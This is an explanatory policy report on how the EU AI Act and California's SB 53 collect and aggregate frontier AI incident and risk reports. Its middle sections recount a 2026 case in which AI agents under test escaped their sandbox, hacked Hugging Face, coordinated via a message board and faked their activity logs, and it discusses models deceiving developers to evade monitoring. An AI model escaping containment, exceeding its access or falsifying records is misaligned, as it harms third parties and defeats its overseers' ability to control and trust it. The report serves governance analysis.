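# Government aggregation of frontier AI risk and incident reports under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

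## The two reporting laws and what an industry-wide picture requires

The European Union and California both require companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to tell a government office about the dangers they see in those models and about incidents involving them. Under the EU's AI Act, companies report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), they report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which ordinarily deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes.

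The models in question are general-purpose. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on the internet, and many other firms build products on it. Few companies can afford to make one. Each developer knows its own models far better than any official does, but it does not see its competitors' incident files. Officials at the two offices could see every developer's files. The wording of the laws and what officials do with the reports they receive will determine whether they get a picture of the whole industry or only a separate file on each firm.

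### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, except for its article on fines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The Commission could not enforce the chapter until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, which remain its first tool of choice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since August 2026, the AI Office can also demand documents and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. It sent its first formal requests for documents on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for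 information*.

In the Act, a developer is a "provider", and the heaviest duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold the European Commission is now reviewing. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

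The AI Office can receive four kinds of document. The first is technical documentation, which providers keep up to date and hand over only on request, under the European Commission's *Article 53*. The second and third come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that providers can use to show they meet their duties. Most of the relevant providers have signed it. Under the Code, a safety framework describes a company's general approach to handling risk, and a model report covers the risks and safeguards of a particular model. The fourth is the incident report, for which the Commission issued a template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

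The stated purpose of the incident channel is modest. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, covers only a single provider tracking a serious incident caused by its model and reporting it along with possible corrective measures. The Commission has said more about the purpose of a related duty, which covers AI systems in high-risk uses. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists aims that include detecting risks early and ensuring accountability.

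The Act uses the word "systemic" narrowly, for a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful models and can spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, from the model to the products and users that depend on it. Each provider assesses this risk for its own models, and Article 55 does not require anyone to assess the combined risk from all models. The Commission can prescribe measurement methods to make documentation "comparable and verifiable", but this power mainly concerns figures for training compute and energy use, and would not make two companies' judgements of danger comparable.

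### What SB 53 asks for

SB 53 grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter bill. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their final report on 17 June 2025. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) presents the bill as a way to put the experts' recommendations into law and calls it "a very light-touch approach". Legislators removed some provisions before passing the bill, including a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

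The law applies to frontier developers, whose models pass a threshold of training compute, and adds duties for large frontier developers, which also pass a revenue threshold. The statute, which anyone can read in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, has them publish some documents and send others to the state. On their own websites, large frontier developers publish a safety framework, and every frontier developer publishes a transparency report with each new model. Two further documents go to Cal OES:

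- **Internal-use summaries.** Large frontier developers summarise, in confidence, their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that they use inside the company. The default interval is three months, though a developer may set another reasonable schedule.
- **Critical safety incident reports.** Any frontier developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

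Members of the public can also report incidents through the same portal. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. From 1 January 2027, it must also produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the Governor with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. Article 55 of the AI Act requires no such report. California's duty covers only incidents, so it doesn't require Cal OES to combine the internal-use summaries, which are the more regular source of information about risk.

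California's lawmakers explained what they wanted more fully than the EU's did. In the findings that open the statute, they describe following the frontier of AI research, warning policymakers and the public about serious risks, and letting the government "monitor, assess, and respond" when dangerous capabilities appear. They also call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", a phrase Cal OES repeats on *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page that leads to the reporting portal. The law makes reporting mandatory but, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed, it prescribes no particular standards for the published disclosures, and developers only have to explain whether and how they handle catastrophic risk.

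### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind California's reporting channel comes from an expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which sums up its approach as "trust but verify". It argues that policy should start from what developers disclose, because they understand their technology best, but that someone independent must be able to check it. To explain the need for checking, the report cites tobacco and energy companies that researched the harm their own products caused and did not fully share the results with policymakers.

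AI developers were not sharing much either. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency index on which the major developers averaged 34% for openness about training data, 31% for how they reduce risks, and 15% for what their models do once people are using them, which is the subject of incident reports.

Bommasani and colleagues propose adverse event reporting, a term from medicine, where doctors and manufacturers tell an agency about side effects that trials missed. They treat it as a way to produce evidence that officials can use to decide whether new rules are necessary. A regulator that collects reports of bad outcomes does not have to guess every danger in advance, and by combining reports from many firms it may find weaknesses that several systems share. This is plausible in AI because a trick that defeats one language model's safeguards often works on others. They therefore suggest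 giving agencies the authority to share anonymised findings with other developers.

They also list ways such a system fails. People under-report even when the law requires reporting, as with reactions to vaccines. Reading the reports takes staff and money, and they cite an estimate of billions of dollars over ten years for the US agency that handles cyber incident reports. They conclude that such systems work best for risks that both regulators and industry want to reduce.

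Verification is weak in practice. Bommasani and colleagues leave much of it to outside testers and whistleblowers. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but the legislature removed audits from the bill, and officials at Cal OES mostly have only what each developer reports about itself. Comparing developers' reports is among the few checks left to them.

### From a pile of reports to a picture

*Aggregation* here means combining reports from several developers to learn something that no single report shows. Some kinds of aggregation are much harder than others.

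Suppose three developers use the same free program to record what their AI agents do, and a fault in the program makes it silently drop entries under heavy load. In March, the first developer reports that it lost forty minutes of records from an internal coding job. It found no harm and restarted the server. In May, the second reports that a warning about an agent reached its security staff six hours late, and attributes the delay to a configuration mistake. In June, the third reports that it cannot work out why an agent deleted some test files. It restored them from a backup and closed the case. Nobody was hurt, so it is doubtful that either law would require any of these reports. An official who read only one of them would file it and reasonably take no further action.

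Counting, the simplest level of aggregation, shows three minor incidents in four months, which gives no reason to act. Linkage means recognising that separate reports concern the same event, cause or component, and here it reveals a repairable fault in a single program. The most demanding level is an assessment of the system as a whole. An analyst would ask who else uses the program, whether an attacker could trigger the fault on purpose, and how much of the industry's ability to monitor its agents depends on it. The answers might justify changes at a fourth developer that has had no incidents and filed no reports.

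*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes reconstructing one incident from analysing many together. It notes the argument that even trivial incidents should be reported because some harms look insignificant individually but are severe in aggregate. It also raises the problem of whether a recurring failure is one incident or several. This complicates the order of the levels, because an official has to link the reports before deciding sensibly whether to count the logging fault once or three times. An official could just as easily group three unrelated reports by mistake because they all say "monitoring failure".

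### Five conditions

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges a reporting system by whether its parts exist. Its criteria include an official channel, a legal duty to report, explicit coverage of near misses, formal arrangements for sharing information between institutions, and published records of how officials handled particular incidents. These criteria are reasonable, but a government could meet all of them without any official ever comparing two companies' reports. An industry-wide picture requires coverage, comparability, linkage, analysis, and publication or feedback.

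Coverage means that reports come from all the developers that matter and cover the events that matter, including faults that have not yet hurt anyone. Gaps in coverage harm aggregation more than they harm ordinary supervision. If the third developer in the example is too small to fall under the law, the government receives only two reports, which look like a coincidence.

The reports must also be comparable, using the same terms for the same things. Sidhu and colleagues found that existing frameworks differ in what they count as an incident and what they ask about it, and that even simple fields can be ambiguous. For instance, a draft template from the Commission asks for an incident's "end date", which one company could read as the day it fixed the system and another as the day the harm stopped. Periodic risk reports are even less standardized. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI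 Model Use* (2026) points out that developers have wide discretion over the contents, especially under SB 53 and New York's nearly identical RAISE Act.

Linking reports requires details such as the name and version of a component, and an analyst who is allowed to read more than one report. Both laws limit access, for understandable reasons. SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know", and the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what providers send under Article 55. Neither restriction clearly prevents an analyst from reading reports across companies, but someone has to make that part of the analyst's job.

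An industry-wide picture also requires analysts with the time and skill to consider whether a logging fault, a late warning and some deleted files are the same problem. Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting reports does not by itself lead to learning. An office can receive and acknowledge reports on time without learning anything from them.

Finally, the findings have to reach someone who can act on them, through publication or private feedback to developers. Legislators and researchers need something published, while the developers in the example need a message this week that names the program. Anonymity is a bigger problem for the developers. A line in a yearly summary that mentions three incidents "involving monitoring software" would protect the companies that reported them, but it would not help a fourth company still running the faulty version.

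## Which events developers must report

Companies make the first decision about whether an incident must be reported to Cal OES or the EU's AI Office. When staff learn that a model has done something it should not have done, lawyers compare the event with a legal definition. If they conclude that it does not fit, the company can lawfully leave it unreported, and officials cannot count it or link it to other incidents. The California and EU definitions therefore limit what the two offices can learn from incident reports.

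### California's four categories

Under SB 53, a developer must report any "critical safety incident". The statute lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
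- A frontier model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The statute also defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

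Only the deception category can apply before harm occurs, which leaves large gaps. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury. If a developer lost control of a model and it caused $900 million in equipment damage without injuring anyone or deceiving the developer, no category would apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "critical safety incident" identically, so those states have the same gaps as California.

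Developers must report to Cal OES within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must give a warning within 24 hours, but it need not go to Cal OES. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, allows but does not require a developer to amend its report when it learns more. Cal OES may adopt a regulation that lets developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of California's, even if no report would then reach the state.

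### The AI Act's serious incidents

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible remedies, and to inform national authorities as well where appropriate.

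The EU's reporting threshold is far lower than California's. A single death is enough, indirect causes count, and there is no fixed monetary minimum for property damage. But the definition still requires that harm has already happened.

For the duty in Article 55, the Act sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns this into days, which the law firm act legal sets out in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*:

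| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

For incidents involving deaths or infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough to require a report. The provider must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California does not require these follow-up reports.

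Article 3(49) of the Act does not include cybersecurity breaches in its list of harms, but the Code sets a deadline for reporting them. A signatory of the Code whose model weights were stolen would have five days to tell the AI Office. In California, the same company could wait until the theft caused an injury before telling Cal OES.

Under the Code, developers should also report data on near misses, but only those that seem connected to a serious incident. A developer with many near misses but no serious incident would have no incident report to include them in.

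### The Hugging Face intrusion

A case from July 2026 shows how hard both definitions are to apply. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had contained the attack and gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible for the breach.

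OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. They escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, having reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the break-in gave access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials.

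In late August, the research nonprofit METR published an outside investigation that revealed more. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

This was an incident in the everyday sense. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies it as one in its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) because a malfunction led directly to an attack that compromised another company's infrastructure.

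### The intrusion under SB 53

Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves only the deception category, whose elements Arnold and Llerena examined in July.

They thought the models might have used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, since the models got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models might also have just used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's finding about the faked logs makes the case for deception considerably stronger. Falsifying the record of its own activity is about as clear an example of a model deceiving the people who monitor it as one could expect to find, although a lawyer could still dispute what the agents were trying to achieve.

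The event must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour. KQED took this to exclude safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. They wrote that the test was meant to elicit hacking in a closed environment and that, as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to elicit an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better. If any evaluation were enough to exempt an event, the deception category would leave out most of what goes wrong while a developer tests a new model, when the developer is least sure what the model will do.

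Arnold and Llerena considered the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest to satisfy. The intrusion did little financial damage and fell far short of an event that kills dozens of people. They wrote that autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. A reasonable reply is that the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. Both happened here on a small scale, and a small event can show that a large one has become more likely. Still, "materially" is vague enough that a company's lawyers could reach either conclusion in good faith.

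At a hearing of the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local's account gives no reasons for this conclusion. A developer that finds a model falsified its logs during testing therefore cannot tell from Snow's answer whether Cal OES would regard that as deception, whether the testing context would matter, or whether only the amount of damage counts.

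The hearing also took place before METR published its findings. The office did not revisit the case in a later statement to Mission Local, saying only that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The test is also somewhat circular. Somebody usually has to investigate an event to know whether it involved deception or showed increased risk. As Arnold and Llerena argue, incident reports are supposed to produce that information, so it makes little sense to require it before a report is due.

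### The intrusion under the AI Act

OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice. The intrusion fits the Code's five-day reporting category for serious cybersecurity breaches very well, but it fits the Act's own list of harms less well. Nobody died or fell ill. Hugging Face stopped the attack, so the disruption was hardly irreversible, and it is doubtful that a platform for sharing models counts as critical infrastructure. Access to internal data and credentials might be serious harm to property, but the Act does not explain how serious the harm must be. Theft of personal data could have raised a fundamental rights question, but the OECD entry records no theft of customer data. A company that had not signed the Code could reasonably argue that it did not have to report the intrusion.

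Even a clear case of serious harm might fall outside the Act, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market or in service. The legal news service MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not extend to real-world testing, but that it is unclear how it applies when a model leaves a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the exemption probably puts the event outside the reporting rules. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, went further, saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

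The Act may apply differently to the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product that people in Europe can use, as the trade association DIGITAL SME points out, and the exemption covers only work done before release. But the German broadcaster DW dates the launch of GPT-5.6 to July, the month of the intrusion, so the exemption may depend on which came first. The Act is harder to apply to the more capable model, which OpenAI described as chiefly responsible for the intrusion and never released. Article 55's duties apply once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Andrš (2026) disagrees in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that the Act may cover models that a company keeps in-house.

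The Commission has taken a middle position. An official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model escapes and affects the EU market (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares a model's escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so on this view the Commission could enforce the Act over the intrusion.

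The official's position is sensible for establishing jurisdiction, but it is a poor way to decide which events are worth knowing about. If the same models had escaped in the same way and broken into a hospital in Ohio, the AI Office could learn just as much about containment, but the official's test would not entitle it to a report.

The Commission can also argue that an escape shows a failure of risk assessment. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers loss of control and starts with a model's large pre-training run. On this view, an escape is evidence that the developer misjudged the risk or secured the model badly, even if the escape was not itself a "serious incident". But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no consensus on how far the AI Office's powers reach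 for models still in testing. If the argument succeeds, it gives the Commission grounds to pursue OpenAI. It would not oblige other developers to report similar escapes, so it would help with enforcement more than with tracking incidents across the industry.

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. An unsigned news article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before these became public. That would put OpenAI's notice no later than 21 July, but it does not show whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline. The AI Office could not have fined OpenAI for being late, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. The AI Office has since sent both companies formal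 requests for information.

Independent security researchers say that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI filed no report about the episode. It says that the agents did harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the researchers' more serious claims. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

The EU received a report on the Hugging Face intrusion partly by luck. The developer had signed a voluntary code, the victim had European customers, and the developer chose to report the intrusion rather than dispute whether it had to. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also argue that this event was reportable but that future events may not be.

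### The case for narrow triggers

Cal OES has a point about cybersecurity. Large companies constantly deal with stolen passwords and fraudulent emails, and reports of these would teach the state very little about AI. Analysts in a small office might also miss an important report if they had to sort through hundreds of minor ones, and a high threshold makes that less likely.

But the Hugging Face intrusion was important because an AI model carried out the attack. A law could easily require a report when a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system and leave out the ordinary case in which a criminal breaks into an AI company.

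Reporting an event that a developer already knows about costs much less than monitoring models to detect such events. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, that wider duties would push costs onto smaller developers and could give established ones a "moat" against competition. He was talking mainly about the staff and technology needed to monitor models throughout development, which are expensive. OpenAI says its own new safeguards for training and testing have caused "great cost and delays". SB 53 requires a report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could write that in an afternoon, though deciding whether the present definition applies might take longer.

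Companies may also look less hard for problems if finding one creates a legal duty to report it. A company has a reason to do a risk assessment badly, or skip it, if only the assessment can trigger that duty and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements and let companies anonymise and combine some of what they report, so that a developer does not suffer for looking carefully.

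### The case for reporting before harm

Arnold and Llerena criticize SB 53 on the grounds that a law requiring reports only after mass injury or a billion dollars of damage mostly tells the government about events it would have learned of from the news. This argument is especially strong if the goal is to combine reports. Disasters are rare and differ from one another, so an office that receives only disaster reports may go years with nothing to compare. Near misses are more common, and the same kind can occur at several companies before anyone is hurt.

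In the summer of 2026, within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also got out of tests and into other organisations' systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Google disclosed a similar case in September, as Soares reports. Four leading developers therefore had the same kind of failure in a single year, and an office that reads every developer's reports should be the first to notice such a pattern. On Cal OES's reading, SB 53 probably would not have required a report of any of these cases, and people learned of the pattern because the companies chose to publish.

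Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that are likely to change what the government or the public understands about risk. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Developers would have to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm followed. Deception alone would require a report, but developers would not have to establish deception before reporting other events.

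They would keep this manageable by requiring less information and allowing more time. Only the most severe events need a response within hours. For others, a developer could send a simple notice while it deals with the problem and a fuller account afterwards. They also want a state agency to have limited power to adjust the reporting triggers, because a type of event that is surprising this year may be routine and well understood in two years.

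The standard "likely to change understanding" is no easier to apply than "deception". Two developers could disagree about what is surprising, and a company that sees a failure every week may stop finding it surprising. A short list of observable events would work better as a minimum, such as a model reaching a network it was not supposed to reach, obtaining credentials nobody gave it, or altering its own logs. A developer can check each of these without deciding what the model intended. The list would miss new kinds of failure, so it would need the broader standard alongside it.

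Research offers only limited guidance on which events should trigger a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that earlier proposals recommended different and sometimes conflicting designs, and that nobody had comprehensively analysed when each one is appropriate. Wider triggers are useful only if someone reads the additional reports. But an office that receives too many reports can still sort them, whereas it cannot recover reports it never received.

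### Attempts to widen the rules

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after Governor Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for this. It wants the law to cover frontier models while they are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

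That wording would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but not a model that deceives only its own developer or one that gets into a public website and takes nothing confidential. The request also focuses on monitoring. Monitoring is useful because developers have to notice an incident before they can report it, but a duty to monitor does not by itself require them to report anything to Cal OES. To give the state a better picture, lawmakers would also have to change the definition of a critical safety incident.

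Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed the specific request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico doubted there was enough time to pass it, according to The Next Web. Mission Local's September account mentions no amendment and still describes the summer's incidents as not covered by SB 53.

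In Europe, the incidents have led lawmakers and legal experts to debate whether the AI Act should be updated to cover models in testing, MLex reported in September. Later that month, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, according to Soares.

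## Which developers and models are covered

A developer has to report an incident only if the law covers both the developer and the model. Under both laws, coverage depends mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU sets one at 10^25.

### What each threshold switches on

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts a training run that it intends to take past that figure. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the definition doesn't depend on where the company is based, though California would struggle to enforce the law against a firm with no presence in the state. Frontier developers must report incidents and publish transparency reports, which can be quite basic, covering things like the release date,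 languages and intended uses.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must also provide the safety framework and the internal-use summaries, and must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments in its transparency reports.

The EU's underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and passing the threshold only creates a presumption that they do. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will pass it. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice may be due before training begins. The provider can argue that its model is an exception that poses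 no systemic risk, but it can't base its argument on its safeguards, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning, called a qualified alert, from the Act's scientific panel. Cal OES has no such power. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the Legislature would have to enact them.

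### Capable developers with little revenue

Revenue is a reasonable guide to how much a company can spend on compliance, but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with rich investors could train a model using more than 10^26 operations, use it only for its own research and sell nothing. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to send Cal OES any internal-use summaries, even though it uses the model only internally.

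The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a large corporation cannot avoid this status by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold while the bill was under discussion, as one of several changes to address opposition.

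The AI Act has no revenue test for the duties in Article 55, so the same laboratory would have to meet all of them once it put the model on the EU market. The European Commission counts internal use as putting a model on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Pure research doesn't clearly fit either description.

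### Capable models trained with less compute

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a fragment of text) that the model learns from. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those count toward the total. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^24, operations. This is roughly a third of the EU's threshold and less than a twentieth of California's, but such a model could be very large and capable.

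Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model, widens the gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the new model's training total generally includes the computing used to produce its private training data, but not the computing used to train the parent. A distilled model could therefore come close to the frontier while its official training total stays low. Some distillation happens without the consent of the parent's owner. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report written with the House select committee on China, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models and replicate their capabilities.

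The totals are also estimates. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, so a provider could report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith for a model that is slightly above the threshold.

The EU addresses these problems through designation, which is a good solution on paper. However, providers of models below the threshold have no duty to notify the Commission, so officials or the scientific panel must find and assess those models themselves. California's statute encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require them to.

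Some older models above the EU's threshold don't have to comply yet. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models they released in the EU before 2 August 2025 meet the rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider builds on the same large pre-training run as one model, so a provider might try to claim the extra time for newer versions.

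### Developers outside the Code of Practice

Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice. In September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

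Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI's refusal to sign the rest makes little difference to risk reporting, because the safety and security chapter covers the safety framework, the model reports and the incident deadlines.

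Meta, a bigger omission, declined to sign in the summer of 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*) and was still missing from the European Commission's list a year later. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and the other major Chinese developers were also missing. Any of these companies could still sign, since the Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline.

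A second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, is easy to confuse with this one but does not cover the reporting of systemic risks. Meta has signed the labelling code and the leading Chinese model developers have not, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

A provider that does not sign the Code of Practice must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain why they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the provider's measures with the Code's. It also warns that these providers may get more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Signatories can expect more trust and possibly smaller fines.

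A non-signatory has more freedom over incident reports, because it is bound only by the Act's "without undue delay" and not by the Code's deadlines. But the guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company, as serious incidents for every provider of a model with systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a non-signatory that doesn't report such a breach risks enforcement.

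The AI Office has started to use its powers on this group. Its first formal requests went to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. The Code has 21 full signatories, so at least ten of the recipients must have signed only part of it or none of it. The requests on copyright and transparency went especially to providers that had skipped the voluntary talks. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that the AI Office expected them either to have signed the Code or to be meeting the requirements of its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

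The table shows how these rules apply to five developers. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so OpenAI, xAI and Meta are assumed to have passed 10^26 operations, which is likely given what they spend on computing. All three are well above the revenue threshold if their affiliates' revenue is included.

| Developer | What it owes in the EU | What it owes in California |
|---|---|---|
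| OpenAI | Safety framework, model reports and incident reports on the Code's deadlines | Incident reports, safety framework, full transparency reports and internal-use summaries |
| xAI | The same safety documents and deadlines as OpenAI; other proof that it meets the transparency and copyright rules | Same as OpenAI |
| Meta | The duties in Article 55, with its own explanation of how it meets them; incident reports "without undue delay" | Same as OpenAI |
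| Mistral AI | Same as OpenAI for any model with systemic risk | Nothing unless it passes 10^26; then incident reports and basic transparency reports, with the rest if it also passes the revenue line |
| DeepSeek | Same as Meta for any model with systemic risk that it releases in the EU | Same conditions as Mistral AI |

### When someone modifies an open-weight model

Both laws are weakest for developers that publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek does. Anyone can download these models, change them and run them without permission.

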